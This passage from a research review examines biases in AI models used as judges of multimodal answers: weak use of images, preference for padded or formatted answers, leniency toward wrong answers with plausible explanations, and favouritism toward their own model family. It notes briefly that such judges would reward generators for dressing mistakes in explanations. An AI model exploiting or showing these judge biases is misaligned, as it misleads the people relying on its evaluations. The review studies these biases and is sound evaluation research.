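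Each model therefore made over half of its errors on questions it answered correctly when asked directly. The rest look like ordinary failures of perception, which better judging instructions alone are unlikely to fix. The split is approximate because a model can answer a question correctly without noticing the detail that was changed.

Park and colleagues also tested answers that combined faulty reasoning with a false visual detail. The judges picked the correct answer over 80% of the time in these cases, but their accuracy dropped by more than 10% when only the visual detail was wrong. Much of their apparent skill at catching visual errors may come from spotting faulty reasoning.

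### Verdicts that change without changing the average

Zou and colleagues describe judges as "nearly blind to images". They have good evidence that images add little to overall accuracy, but the image reliance score can't show that a judge didn't use the image, because the score equals the share of verdicts the image corrects minus the share it makes wrong.

GPT-4o's score of 0.99 on MLLM-as-a-Judge means that it gave about 77 more correct verdicts out of 7,756 with the image than without it. The image could have corrected 77 verdicts and made none wrong, or corrected 1,077 and made 1,000 wrong. In the first case GPT-4o hardly used the image, and in the second it used the image often and badly. Khanbayov and Kurban (2026), in *A Low Grounding Score Is Not an Ungrounded Judge*, prove that the accuracy gap can't exceed the share of verdicts that change. A large gap therefore shows that many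 verdicts changed, though many may have changed even when the gap is small.

Zou and colleagues' own results suggest that gains and losses were cancelling out, since the image helped more on misleading pairs than on other pairs for every judge and both benchmarks. They also report that informativeness bias was up to 18.6 points higher without the image, and treat this as further support. But this is arithmetically the same finding, because the change in bias equals the difference between the image's effects on the two groups of pairs.

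Suppose that a judge with an image reliance score of 2 had this 18.6-point difference on a benchmark with 32% misleading pairs. If m is the image's effect on misleading pairs and r its effect on the rest, then

0.32m + 0.68r = 2 and m − r = 18.6

so m ≈ 14.6 and r ≈ −4.0. The image would add nearly 15 points where detail misleads and cost 4 points elsewhere, yet the judge would look almost indifferent to it overall.

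Khanbayov and Kurban counted changed verdicts directly, though on a different task. Their nine judges gave individual scores to step-by-step answers about charts, maps and other figures. When a blank image replaced the real one, GPT-4o changed its verdict in 35% to 95% of cases, depending on the dataset.

A changed verdict doesn't prove that the judge used the image well. The four proprietary judges changed 77% of verdicts when the image was blank but 57% when it was replaced with an unrelated one, which suggests that part of the effect was a reaction to having no image. Four general-purpose open models showed the reverse pattern, changing 24% of verdicts with a blank image and 41% with an unrelated one.

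A better test keeps the original image. Khanbayov and Kurban gave each judge a correct answer and a version with one false visual claim, and checked whether it scored the correct one higher. A judge that couldn't see the image should score the correct answer higher at most half the time. The judges beat that rate in 27 of 36 combinations of judge and dataset. Gemini 3.5 Flash, a 2026 model and the newest of the nine, scored the correct answer higher in 72% to 100% of cases. Some individual results are imprecise because two of the four datasets have only 16 and 22 items.

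Llama 3.2 11B gave the correct answer a higher score on all 22 map questions, but its verdicts on those questions never changed when the researchers blanked or swapped the image. The researchers had used a pass mark to turn scores into verdicts, which can hide the image's influence. When they edited the maps to make the false claims true, the model's average score moved from 8.2 to 6.5, but individual scores rarely crossed the pass mark.

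In their study of explanations, Cai and colleagues likewise found that in 40 of 44 combinations of judge and condition, judges were worse at separating right from wrong answers when given a blank image. For the pairs in Zou and colleagues' study, it is still unclear how many verdicts the image corrected and how many it made wrong. They could count both without new experiments, because they already ran every judge with and without the image.

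## Tests that lengthen or explain the same answer

The answers that Zou and colleagues compared differ in many ways, so it is hard to tell which difference a judge responded to. Some researchers instead change only one thing about an answer.

Suppose the answer is again that the train in the park has six cars, when it actually has four. A test can lengthen this answer in three ways. Padding repeats what the answer already says ("The train has six cars, so there are six cars in total"). Added true content is correct information, such as the colour of the cars. An added argument gives reasons for the answer ("Counting back from the engine, six separate cars are visible").

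A good judge should ignore the padding or mark it down slightly. It can credit the colour if the question calls for it, but a judge that lets the colour outweigh the wrong count has an informativeness bias. A good judge can use the argument to decide what to check, but should still reject the answer because the image contradicts it. The three changes overlap, since padding can make an answer clearer and most arguments contain some true description.

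### Padding alone

Lee and colleagues tested padding on 200 samples from MM-JudgeBias. They wrote a longer version of each answer by hand, adding redundant or filler sentences without changing the meaning. This padding is less likely to have improved the answers than GPT-4's rewriting in the 2024 experiment. Each judge compared the two versions in both orders. The score is the share of comparisons in which the judge chose the original.

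Some of the five judges strongly favoured the padded version. Judges that changed their verdicts when the order changed also tended to do worse on the padding test. Lee and colleagues conclude that the judges are more vulnerable to verbosity bias than to position bias, but this comparison is shaky because the two tests have different baselines. A judge unaffected by order would score 100% on the position test, while a judge unaffected by length would score about 50% on the padding test, because the prompt required a winner. Only a padding score well below 50% shows a preference for longer answers.

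### Length or completeness

Padding tests show whether a judge favors extra words, but not whether it can distinguish extra words from extra substance. Soumik (2026) used two kinds of pairs to separate the two in a text-only study, also called *Judging the Judges* but unrelated to the one by Laskar and colleagues.

The 50 expansion pairs each contain a short answer and a version that Gemini 2.5 Flash expanded, with the aim of adding elaboration but no new facts. The short answers average 64 words and the expanded ones 178. The right verdict is supposed to be a tie, and the measure of bias is

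expansion bias = share of pairs where the judge picks the longer answer − share where it picks the shorter

Each of the 25 truncation pairs contains a full answer and a copy cut to about 40% of its length. The full answers average 485 words. In these pairs, the longer answer is more complete and should win.

High accuracy on the truncation pairs means little by itself, because a judge that always picked the longer answer would get every pair right. A judge that values completeness would also get them right, but would show little or no preference on the expansion pairs.

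The table compares results under a minimal prompt and a combined remedy. In the remedy, the judge is prompted to reason step by step and score five criteria. The comparison is then repeated with the answers in the opposite order, and differing verdicts count as a tie. The last two columns show agreement with human preferences on 400 pairs from MT-Bench, a text benchmark.

| Judge | Expansion bias, minimal prompt | Expansion bias, combined remedy | Truncation accuracy, minimal prompt | Human agreement, minimal prompt | Human agreement, combined remedy |
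|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.44 | +0.56 | 88% | 65.0% | 69.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | +0.32 | 100% | 66.0% | 65.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | +0.36 | 100% | 63.5% | 71.0% |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | +0.28 | 96% | 65.0% | 65.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | +0.14 | 100% | 58.0% | 69.5% |

With the minimal prompt, Claude and GPT-4o nearly always picked the complete answer and didn't favour the expanded ones, so they seem to distinguish completeness from length. Llama and the two Gemini models favoured longer answers on both kinds of pairs. Their expansion bias was below the +1 that a judge following length alone would have, so they also responded to something other than length.

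Soumik describes Claude as preferring shorter answers, but its score of −0.12 is a net difference of six pairs out of 50, which could easily be chance. If the preference is real, judges differ in the direction of their bias as well as its size. The gap of 0.56 between Llama and Claude is much harder to explain by chance.

Sixteen of the 50 "expansions" came out shorter than the original answers. Soumik kept them and scored verdicts by actual length, but the longer answer in those pairs is the original, not the padded one. An earlier analysis confused an answer's position with its length, and the paper still contains a claim that all five judges prefer concise answers, which the corrected figures contradict. No human checked whether the expansions were better than the originals, and a reader might reasonably prefer a 178-word answer to a 64-word one, even without new facts.

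Formatting affected every judge except Llama more than length did. Soumik showed the judges the same content in plain prose and in markdown, with formatting such as headings and bullet points, in both orders. On the same scale from −1 to +1, the preference for markdown was +0.76 for Gemini Pro, +0.72 for Gemini Flash, +0.68 for Claude, +0.40 for Llama and +0.10 for GPT-4o. In a check on 30 of these pairs, two people chose markdown 57% of the time on average, while the four judges other than GPT-4o chose it 73% to 97% of the time. If longer answers also tend to have more formatting, a preference for formatting could look like a preference for length in a study of unedited answers.

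### Remedies that raised agreement and length bias together

The combined remedy raised agreement with people by 11.5 points for Claude, 7.5 for Gemini Flash and 4.5 for Llama, with little change for the other two judges. But it increased the preference for longer answers in four of the five. Step-by-step reasoning alone didn't reduce this preference in any of them.

One possible explanation is that the people whose votes make up MT-Bench also like longer answers. The five criteria may also contribute, since they include completeness and depth of reasoning. These are guesses, and with only 50 pairs the smaller changes may be noise. Still, higher agreement with people doesn't prove that a remedy has reduced length bias.

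How well a remedy works also depends on the benchmark. Soumik tried the remedies on 200 items from LLMBar, a text benchmark where one answer is clearly better and the other is superficially appealing. On its own, repeating each comparison with the answers in the opposite order reduced GPT-4o's accuracy from 73.4% to 62.3%. This method records a tie when the two verdicts differ, and a tie is always wrong on LLMBar. A tie is often right on MT-Bench, where people called 97 of the 400 pairs ties. Step-by-step reasoning did better on LLMBar, raising Claude's accuracy from 74.0% to 87.0%.

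### Adding an explanation to a fixed answer

Explanations are a harder case than padding because they are often useful, for example when they point the judge to the relevant part of a chart. Cai and colleagues built the JUPE (Judge Under Plausible Explanation) benchmark, dated October 2026, to test whether explanations help judges tell right answers from wrong ones or just make them accept more of both.

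JUPE's main set has 180 questions about medical images, charts and pictures that tend to provoke hallucinations. Cai and colleagues removed questions that GPT-5.4 got wrong or flagged as faulty. The smaller GPT-5.4 mini then answered the rest, getting 84 right and 96 wrong. The wrong answers are therefore real mistakes by a fairly capable model, which makes them harder to spot than invented errors.

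Fourteen judges, six commercial and eight open, received the image, the question and the answer, but no reference answer. They chose one of four labels, from "definitely incorrect" to "definitely correct", and Cai and colleagues counted the lower two as rejection. The judges then assessed the same answers with different explanations attached:

- **Plain justification:** GPT-5.4 mini looked at the image and the answer and explained why this was the answer.
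- **Original reasoning:** the step-by-step reasoning that GPT-5.4 mini wrote when it first answered the question.
- **Persuasive version:** a rewrite of that reasoning meant to convince the reader.
- **Generic text:** a vague paragraph that would fit almost any image.
- **Mismatched reasoning:** reasoning about a different question from the same domain.

These are the averages across the 14 judges:

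| Explanation | Wrong answers rejected | Right answers rejected |
|---|---|---|
| None | 42.4% | 23.3% |
| Plain justification | 29.7% | 12.6% |
| Original reasoning | 28.6% | 11.7% |
| Persuasive version | 29.9% | 12.6% |
| Generic text | 45.5% | 25.1% |
| Mismatched reasoning | 74.5% | 54.0% |

The average judge accepted more than half of the wrong answers when they had no explanation and about 70% when they had a plain justification. Persuasive writing had no additional effect on average, so an explanation can mislead a judge even if it isn't written to persuade.

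The explanations also changed confident verdicts. When wrong answers that a judge had called "definitely incorrect" came with a plausible explanation, the judge accepted 36% to 39% of them and called 23% "definitely correct". Some of these reversals would have happened anyway, because verdicts vary between runs. But with generic text instead of an explanation, the judge accepted only 10% and called only 7% "definitely correct".

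### Why overall accuracy barely moved

Average accuracy fell from 58.3% to between 56.4% and 56.7%. With a plain justification, the average judge accepted about 12 more of the 96 wrong answers but also about 9 more of the 84 right ones, a net loss of about 3 correct verdicts out of 180.

The size of this loss depends on JUPE's unusually high share of wrong answers. Suppose that only 20% of a generator's answers were wrong and the rejection rates stayed the same. Accuracy would then be

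without explanations: 0.20 × 42.4 + 0.80 × 76.7 ≈ 69.8%

with plain justifications: 0.20 × 29.7 + 0.80 × 87.4 ≈ 75.9%

With explanations, the judge would look about six points better but miss more of the errors. That might be acceptable if the only goal is to maximise the number of correct verdicts, but not if the judge is used to catch dangerous mistakes in medical answers.

The shift also inflates the generator's apparent performance. GPT-5.4 mini got 46.7% of the main set right. A benchmark that counted the answers the average judge accepted would report about 66% for the answers alone and 78% with plain justifications. A generator that explains its answers could therefore gain 12 points over an equally accurate one that doesn't. In training, the same judge would reward the generator for adding plausible explanations to its mistakes.

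### Discriminability and the decision criterion

Cai and colleagues used signal detection theory to separate a judge's skill from its leniency. The theory treats each verdict as if the judge gave the answer an internal score for correctness and accepted it if the score was above a cutoff. Right answers tend to score higher than wrong ones, but the two sets of scores overlap. In the standard model, both sets follow bell curves of the same width.

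Discriminability, written d′, is the distance between the centres of the two curves, in standard deviations. A judge with a d′ of 0 can't tell right answers from wrong ones. The decision criterion, c, is the position of the cutoff relative to the midpoint between the curves. A negative c means that the judge leans towards acceptance. If W is the share of wrong answers rejected and R is the share of right answers rejected, then

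d′ = z(W) − z(R)

c = ½ [z(W) + z(R)]

The function z converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve, so that z(0.5) = 0 and z(0.16) is about −1.

With the average rates for no explanation, z(0.424) ≈ −0.19 and z(0.233) ≈ −0.73, so

d′ ≈ −0.19 + 0.73 = 0.54

c ≈ ½ (−0.19 − 0.73) = −0.46

With a plain justification, z(0.297) ≈ −0.53 and z(0.126) ≈ −1.15, so

d′ ≈ −0.53 + 1.15 ≈ 0.61

c ≈ ½ (−0.53 − 1.15) = −0.84

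The judges' cutoff moved a long way towards acceptance, while their ability to separate right answers from wrong ones (d′) hardly changed. If the explanations had mainly helped the judges check the answers, the judges would have rejected more wrong answers and fewer right ones, and d′ would have risen much more.

Cai and colleagues calculate c and d′ for each judge and then average the changes. Plain justifications changed c by an average of −0.39 (95% confidence interval −0.50 to −0.29) and d′ by +0.04 (−0.16 to +0.26). The interval for d′ is wide compared with its starting value of about 0.5, so explanations may still moderately raise or lower discriminability. The original reasoning and the persuasive versions gave similar results.

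Based on a human check of 59 items, about 7% of the reference answers may be wrong. Such errors could make the judges look worse at telling right answers from wrong ones, but they can't easily explain the change in c, because the answers and labels were the same in every condition.

### What the control explanations rule out

The generic text made judges slightly stricter, raising c by 0.08 on average, so the extra text alone doesn't explain why judges accepted more answers when plausible explanations came with them. This control isn't perfect, because people rated the generic text as less readable than the real explanations. The generic text also ends with a statement of only "moderate confidence", which might itself make a judge more cautious.

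Mismatched reasoning made all 14 judges stricter, raising c by an average of 0.95. They rejected 54.0% of the correct answers, compared with 23.3% when there was no explanation. They were told to judge whether the final answer was correct based on the image, and an irrelevant explanation doesn't make a correct answer wrong. The judges evidently gave far too much weight to whether the explanation supported the answer, compared with whether the image did.

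Lee and colleagues describe a similar case in which text was added to the question. The image showed a travel bag that attaches to luggage, and the answer described it too narrowly as a laptop or tablet bag. One judge assessed this answer correctly from the image. After the researchers added a written description of the bag, the judge accepted the answer, citing the description's mention of a flat, rectangular shape.

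JUPE doesn't separate an explanation's argument from the true visual details it contains. A test could add the same details to an answer, with and without the claim that they support it. If both versions made judges more lenient, the cause would be closer to informativeness bias than to plausibility capture.

### The judges that resisted

When wrong answers came with explanations, the eight open judges rejected them less often, by about 20 points on average. Four of the six commercial judges also rejected them less often, by 4 to 13 points, while the other two, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna, rejected them more often.

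Gemini 3.1 Pro rejected 61.5% of wrong answers without an explanation and 67.7% with a plain justification. Its criterion rose by 0.11 or 0.12 whether the explanation was plain, persuasive or generic, so it seems to have become slightly stricter whenever there was extra text. Skill at the questions alone doesn't explain this, because it answered 65.0% of them correctly when asked directly, against 73.9% for Gemini 3 Flash, which became more lenient. A possible reason for the difference is that Cai and colleagues ran Gemini 3.1 Pro with a low level of reasoning and the other commercial judges with minimal reasoning or none.

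GPT-5.6 Luna could barely tell right from wrong answers at first, with a d′ of about 0.17. Its d′ rose by 0.50 with plain justifications, but it also rose by 0.29 with generic text, even though that text contains nothing useful about the image.

Luna was less resistant on a second set of 120 questions about everyday scenes, each with one right and one wrong answer. Explanations written by Grok 4.6 reduced Luna's rejection of wrong answers from 75.0% to 70.8% and Gemini 3.1 Pro's from 92.5% to 90.8%. The average for the 12 judges tested on this set fell from 73.0% to 57.5%, and the open judges again accounted for most of the decline. Explanations may therefore affect stronger judges much less, although GPT-5.4 mini still lost more than 13 points.

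On the same questions, Cai and colleagues also drew a red box around the object named in the answer. The box shows where the object is but not whether it is the right answer. Even so, when given both the box and a plain justification, judges rejected only 50.3% of wrong answers.

### Questions that judges could answer themselves

To test whether judges rely on explanations only when they can't work out the answer, Cai and colleagues had GPT-5.4 mini write deliberately wrong answers to 70 easy questions. The judges answered 93.2% of them correctly when asked directly, and rejected about 84% of the wrong answers when there was no explanation.

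Persuasive explanations lowered the rejection rate to about 77%, with drops for 11 of the 14 judges. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite answered every question correctly, but its rejection rate still fell by 6.2 points. So being able to answer a question isn't enough to protect a judge, though it seems to help, since the average drop on the main set was 12.5 points. This test didn't include plain justifications, so the effect of ordinary explanations on easy questions is unknown. It also didn't include any correct answers for the judges to assess, so it can't show whether they became more lenient or worse at telling right from wrong.

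The judges still used the image when they had an explanation. Cai and colleagues' blank-image test included plain, original and persuasive explanations, and the real image nearly always helped judges separate right answers from wrong ones.

### Other formats and other writers

Changing how judges gave their verdicts didn't remove the effect. Cai and colleagues tested six open judges with several numerical scales and with instructions to reason before answering. Explanations still raised the ratings of wrong answers by 0.08 to 0.15 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with about 0.14 in the main format. The rise was 0.20 to 0.23 when the explanation and the answer formed a single response. Real answers often come in that form, so JUPE's main results may understate the problem for these judges. Warnings and other prompt changes gave only uneven protection.

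The effect also didn't depend on which model wrote the explanation. The average rejection of wrong answers fell by 12.7 points when GPT-5.4 mini wrote the plain justifications and by 12.4 points when Gemini 3 Flash wrote them.

Which model wrote the answer may matter more. GPT-5.4 mini rejected only 17.7% of its own wrong answers when they had no explanation, the lowest rate of all 14 judges. In a smaller test with 50 wrong answers from Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-5.4 mini rejected 28.0%. Gemini 3 Flash showed the same pattern, rejecting 31.2% of its own wrong answers and 40.6% of GPT-5.4 mini's. The two sets contain different answers, and the differences in rejection rates could be due to chance. Even if they are real, they needn't mean that a model favours its own writing, because a model that misreads a chart when answering will probably misread it again when judging.

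## Do judges favour their own model family?

The JUPE figures on judges' leniency towards their own answers covered only wrong answers. When a judge scores right and wrong answers together, it may give its own answers higher scores simply because they are better.

### Separating preference from quality

Lee and colleagues report self-preference in multimodal judges. GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite and Qwen2.5-VL-7B wrote the responses in MM-JudgeBias and later judged them. On average, these judges scored their own responses more favourably than those of the other two models. Lee and colleagues describe no correction for response quality, and each question seems to have had a response from only one of the three models, so a model that happened to get easier questions would receive higher scores from every judge, including itself.

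Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges Matters*, show how misleading such a comparison can be. In their text-only study, judges from four open model families compared answers written by the same four families, though no model judged its own answers. A family's support is the share of comparisons it won, with half a win for each pair where the verdict changed with the order. These are the results for two of the families:

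| Family | Support from its own judge | The same judge's average support for other families | Support from the other three judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 62.0% | 46.0% | 54.4% |
| Yi | 49.7% | 50.1% | 42.1% |

Compared with the other judges, the Qwen judge and the Yi judge each gave their own family an extra 7.6 points. Without that comparison, the Qwen judge gave Qwen 16 points more support than it gave other families, and the Yi judge looks fair. The results differ because the other judges also rated Qwen's answers as good and Yi's as poor.

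Awuni and colleagues write the support that judge j gives candidate c as

P(j, c) = μ + a(j) + b(c) + γ(j, c)

Here μ is the overall average, a is the judge's general generosity, b is the candidate's general quality, and γ is any extra support this judge gives this candidate. Comparing one judge's scores for different candidates leaves b in the result, while comparing different judges' scores for the same candidate removes it. In this study, the within-judge measure correlated at 0.95 with the families' estimated ability, so it mostly reflected quality. After the correction, all four families received extra support from their own judge, ranging from 3.4 to 8.4 points.

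### Twelve models scoring one another's captions

Koyama and colleagues make the same kind of comparison for image captions with their method, Philautia-Eval. The 12 models are GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and ten open models with about 4 to 28 billion parameters. Each model captioned the same 4,500 images and scored all 54,000 captions from 0 to 100, once with human-written captions as references and once without them, for a total of 1,296,000 scores. Koyama and colleagues rescaled the scores to between 0 and 1.

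The raw averages aren't comparable because some judges are much stricter than others. DeepSeek-VL2 gave an average of 0.819, while Molmo gave 0.490. Koyama and colleagues therefore standardised the averages twice, each time subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation.

The first step standardises each judge's scores, which removes differences in strictness and in how widely judges spread their scores. The second step standardises the results for each generator, which removes differences in caption quality as the judges see it. This is how it works with three models, where each cell gives the raw average, the value after the first step and the final value:

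| | Judge A | Judge B | Judge C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Captions by A | 0.80 → 1.07 → **1.18** | 0.70 → 0.27 → 0.08 | 0.60 → −0.71 → −1.26 |
| Captions by B | 0.70 → 0.27 → 0.08 | 0.80 → 1.07 → **1.18** | 0.60 → −0.71 → −1.26 |
| Captions by C | 0.50 → −1.34 → −0.71 | 0.50 → −1.34 → −0.71 | 0.70 → 1.41 → **1.41** |

The diagonal holds the self-scores, which Koyama and colleagues call philautia scores, after the Greek word for self-love. A positive self-score means a judge rates its own captions higher than the judges do on average, after adjusting for how strict each judge is. Model C has the highest self-score, even though A and B gave their own captions higher raw scores, because the other judges ranked C's captions last while C ranked them first.

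All 12 models had positive self-scores, with and without references:

| Model | Self-score with references | Self-score without references |
|---|---|---|
| InternVL2.5-8B | 3.02 | 3.03 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.64 | 1.84 |
| Molmo-7B-D | 2.62 | 0.86 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 2.36 | 1.26 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-Vicuna-7B | 2.16 | 1.09 |
| Eagle2-9B | 1.52 | 1.05 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 1.37 | 1.10 |
| DeepSeek-VL2 | 1.33 | 2.00 |
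| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 1.19 | 1.83 |
| GPT-4o | 0.55 | 1.08 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 0.49 | 1.12 |
| Phi-3.5-Vision | Above 0 | 1.26 |

There is clearly some kind of self-preference. If the 12 scores were independent and equally likely to be positive or negative, all of them would be positive about once in 4,096 tries.

The ranking of the models is much less certain. Molmo had the third-highest self-score with references and the lowest without them. Removing the references lowered the score for six models and raised it for four. Koyama and colleagues describe GPT-4o as having relatively low self-preference, which fits its score of 0.55 with references, but its score of 1.08 without them is ordinary.

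### What the self-scores leave out

Self-scores are relative, so they don't measure how many points a judge adds to its own captions. If judge C had given its own captions 0.61 instead of 0.70, the first step would still turn its three scores into −0.71, −0.71 and 1.41, and every final value in the small matrix would stay the same. A one-point preference on the 100-point scale can therefore produce the same results as a ten-point preference.

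With 12 judges, the scores also cannot exceed √11 ≈ 3.32. A model reaches this maximum when the other 11 judges all give the same standardised score and only its own score differs. InternVL's 3.02 is close to the maximum, so InternVL stood apart from the other judges on its own captions, but the gap could still be small in points.

One judge's bias can also make other judges look biased. Suppose judges A and B both give 0.75 to A's captions, 0.75 to B's and 0.50 to C's, so neither favours itself. If judge C's scores stay as they were in the table, A and B still get self-scores of 0.71, because C prefers its own captions and gives theirs lower scores. With 12 models, a single outlying judge could add at most about 0.30 to each of the other models' self-scores, but several could add more. So the 12 positive scores don't prove that all 12 models favour themselves.

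An outlier can also hide self-preference. LLaVA-1.5 gave Qwen2.5-VL's captions a standardised score of −3.25, the lowest in the whole matrix with references. The 12 scores for a generator must average 0 with a standard deviation of 1, so the other 11 judges, including Qwen2.5-VL itself, averaged about 0.30 with a standard deviation of only 0.21. Qwen2.5-VL gave itself 0.49. Measured against those 11 scores, that is

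(0.49 − 0.30) / 0.21 ≈ 0.9

Koyama and colleagues recalculated the matrix without LLaVA-1.5 and got 0.934. One judge had therefore cut Qwen2.5-VL's self-score almost in half.

Outlying judges would matter less if the comparison group contained no competitors. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a text-only study of medical answers, compares the score each answer gets from its own judge with the scores from a panel of outside judges. It still finds self-preference after accounting for answer position and generosity in scoring. *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a multilingual benchmark, measures how much more each judge favours a related model than human labels do, then subtracts the same quantity for six control judges. The result is positive for most pairs of judge and generator.

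Relying on human labels alone can exaggerate a judge's bias towards its own model. Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2024), in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, compared GPT-4's judgements with votes from Chatbot Arena, where people choose between two models' answers. GPT-4 agreed with 94.5% of the votes for its own answers (1,852 of 1,960) but only 42.5% of the votes for the other model's answers (118 of 278). Wataoka and colleagues take the difference of 52 percentage points as the bias. But label errors can inflate this figure, as they can inflate informativeness bias, and the effect is large for a model that usually wins. People preferred GPT-4's answer in 88% of these cases, so if 10% of the votes were wrong at random, a flawless judge would agree with only 22% of the votes against GPT-4.

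Koyama and colleagues have no human scores for the 54,000 captions, so they can't tell whether a judge that disagrees with the others is wrong. If Gemini correctly named an unusual bird in a caption and most of the smaller models didn't recognise the bird, Gemini would rightly score the caption higher than they would. Comparing judges on the same caption doesn't remove this justified self-preference.

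In text-only work, justified self-preference seems to be common among strong models. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (Żatuchin, 2026) summarises a 2025 study by Wei-Lin Chen and colleagues, which found that on tasks with checkable answers, strong judges mostly preferred their own answers because those answers were correct. It would be worth checking how much of Gemini's self-score this explains.

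The captions are also very short because the models were asked for one sentence. This keeps length and formatting from affecting the scores much, but leaves little room for a recognisable style. Self-preference might be stronger for long answers about charts or documents, or weaker if those answers give judges more to check, but Philautia-Eval doesn't show which.

### A shared taste or a taste for oneself

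Żatuchin's own analysis suggests that self-preference can be very small. It uses a 2025 experiment in which five text models chose between a description written by a human and one written by one of the same five models. Żatuchin measures the own-model premium as the average of the diagonal cells minus the average of the other cells. This removes the effects of some writers being chosen more often by all judges, and of some judges choosing model-written descriptions more often whichever model wrote them. For the small matrix above, the premium would be 0.77 − 0.60 = 0.17.

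The own-family premium across products, paper abstracts and films was 1.9 percentage points (95% interval −0.8 to 4.6), which could be chance. The experiment had a 97% chance of detecting a premium of five points, so a large effect is unlikely for these models and tasks. All five models did tend to prefer text written by models. They chose GPT-4's product descriptions over human ones 77% to 95% of the time, while people chose GPT-4's 36% of the time.

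This doesn't contradict the 12 positive self-scores. Standardisation would reveal a consistent premium of two points but hide how small it was. The tasks also differ, and Żatuchin's five models all date from 2024 or earlier. Żatuchin runs a company that measures how AI systems describe brands, and says the question bears on its business.

Other results from text-only work are mixed. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, tested 20 judges on pairs of answers of equal quality. According to Żatuchin, eight favoured their own answers and nine favoured the other model's. *CAREBench* (2026), a child-safety benchmark, found no strong pattern of judges going easier on their own family. It seems better to measure self-preference for each judge and task than to assume a standard size.

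Koyama and colleagues could settle how large this bias is in multimodal judges by using the scores they already have to report how many extra points judges give their own model's outputs. They use the scores to build POMMS, an ensemble of judges meant to reduce the bias.

### Preferences between related models

"Family" is a loose term for multimodal models, because developers often combine one model's language component with another's vision encoder or training data. Four of the 12 models use a version of Qwen as their language model: Qwen2.5-VL, Molmo, Eagle2 and LLaVA-OneVision. Nine of the 12 scores these models gave one another were positive. Nine or more heads in 12 coin tosses would happen about 7% of the time. Koyama and colleagues also counted the positive scores within each of the 495 possible groups of four models, and the Qwen group had the second-highest count. This is decent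 evidence of mutual preference, though a count of positive scores doesn't show how strong the preference is.

LLaVA-1.5 favoured its two successors, with standardised scores of 1.40 for LLaVA-NeXT and 1.30 for LLaVA-OneVision. LLaVA-NeXT reuses some of LLaVA-1.5's instruction data and its connector, the part that passes visual information to the language model. LLaVA-OneVision was trained partly on image descriptions written by a larger LLaVA-NeXT model.

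LLaVA-OneVision belongs to both groups. LLaVA-1.5 favoured it even though the two use different language models (Qwen2 in LLaVA-OneVision, Vicuna in LLaVA-1.5) and different vision encoders, so a shared language model can't explain the preference. Overlapping training data could, but the evidence is one score from one judge.

Koyama and colleagues also found a strong mutual preference between GPT-4o and DeepSeek-VL2, which come from different developers. They suggest that the two may have similar alignment standards or training data that circulates between models. Because OpenAI hasn't disclosed GPT-4o's training data, outsiders can't check this explanation. A panel that excludes only judges of the generator's own brand could still have such a preference.

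### Familiar text and repeated mistakes

Koyama and colleagues propose high likelihood as a general cause of model preference, and reused components and overlapping training data as causes of preference within families. They didn't test any of these. The ideas come largely from text-only research, which has tested some of them.

The likelihood explanation starts from how a model writes. It tends to choose tokens, which are words or parts of words, that it considers probable. When the same model judges the text, those tokens are likely to look probable again. Researchers often measure this with perplexity:

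perplexity = exp(−average log-probability per token)

Wataoka and colleagues found that most of the open judges they tested favoured answers with low perplexity, meaning text that the judge could easily predict. Several did so more than people did. At similar perplexity, most of these judges treated their own answers and other models' alike, which suggests that they favoured familiar text regardless of who wrote it. Wataoka and colleagues couldn't obtain perplexities for GPT-4, the judge with the largest measured bias.

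Awuni and colleagues found a similar pattern between families. The average log-probability per token was −0.69 for answers from the judge's own family and −1.38 for other answers (perplexities of about 2 and 4). When they added likelihood to their statistical model, the estimated effect of shared family fell by 61%. They rightly don't claim that likelihood causes 61% of the effect, since good answers might be both easier to predict and more deserving of a high score.

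Likelihood probably explains only part of self-preference. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) compares outputs within the same range of perplexity. In the quarter with the lowest perplexity, the self-preference ratio (above 1 indicates self-preference) was 1.48 on a coding benchmark and 1.03 on a health benchmark. The coding result is hard to explain by familiarity alone, although a judge's own outputs may still have been the most familiar in that quarter.

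The best test would change how predictable an answer is without changing its quality. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) comes fairly close by changing the style of responses to open-ended text tasks. According to Żatuchin, rewriting both answers in the same style reduced self-preference by a third to a half.

Images complicate the likelihood explanation because a multimodal model's predictions depend on how it interprets the image. In one of Koyama and colleagues' examples, Gemini's caption mistook wood for beehives and mentioned a beekeeper who wasn't in the picture. Most judges scored the caption lower than usual, but Gemini gave it 1.00, compared with its average of 0.76. If Gemini makes the same mistake when judging, it will assign a high likelihood to a caption about beehives. The high score could then come from a visual blind spot that affects both writing and judging, without any preference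 for Gemini's style.

Researchers could separate these causes by measuring each caption's likelihood with and without the image. If judges favour captions that are likely even without the image, style is probably involved. If only the likelihood with the image predicts their scores, shared perception is a better explanation. The ten open models in Philautia-Eval would allow this test, since anyone running them can obtain token probabilities.

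### Recognising one's own writing

A judge might also favour its own text because it can recognise that text as its own. Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024), in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, tested this with summaries of news articles. GPT-4 could tell its own summaries from those of people and two other models with 73.5% accuracy. After fine-tuning on 500 examples, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 both exceeded 90%.

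The models that were better at recognising their own summaries also favoured them more, in a roughly linear relationship. Other versions that Panickssery and colleagues trained on unrelated tasks, such as counting vowels, followed the same trend. The researchers acknowledge that the correlation doesn't prove that recognition causes preference. Training a model to pick out its own summaries could also strengthen its response to whatever features already made it prefer them.

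They also labelled the summaries with their sources, then swapped the labels. On one dataset, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 switched to preferring the summary labelled as their own. On the other, the swap made no clear difference, and Llama 2 didn't respond clearly on either. Labels can therefore influence some judges, but removing them may not help much. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, revealing which model wrote each answer reduced self-preference by about 8%, so the judges were evidently responding mostly to the answers themselves.

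### Preferences passed on through training data

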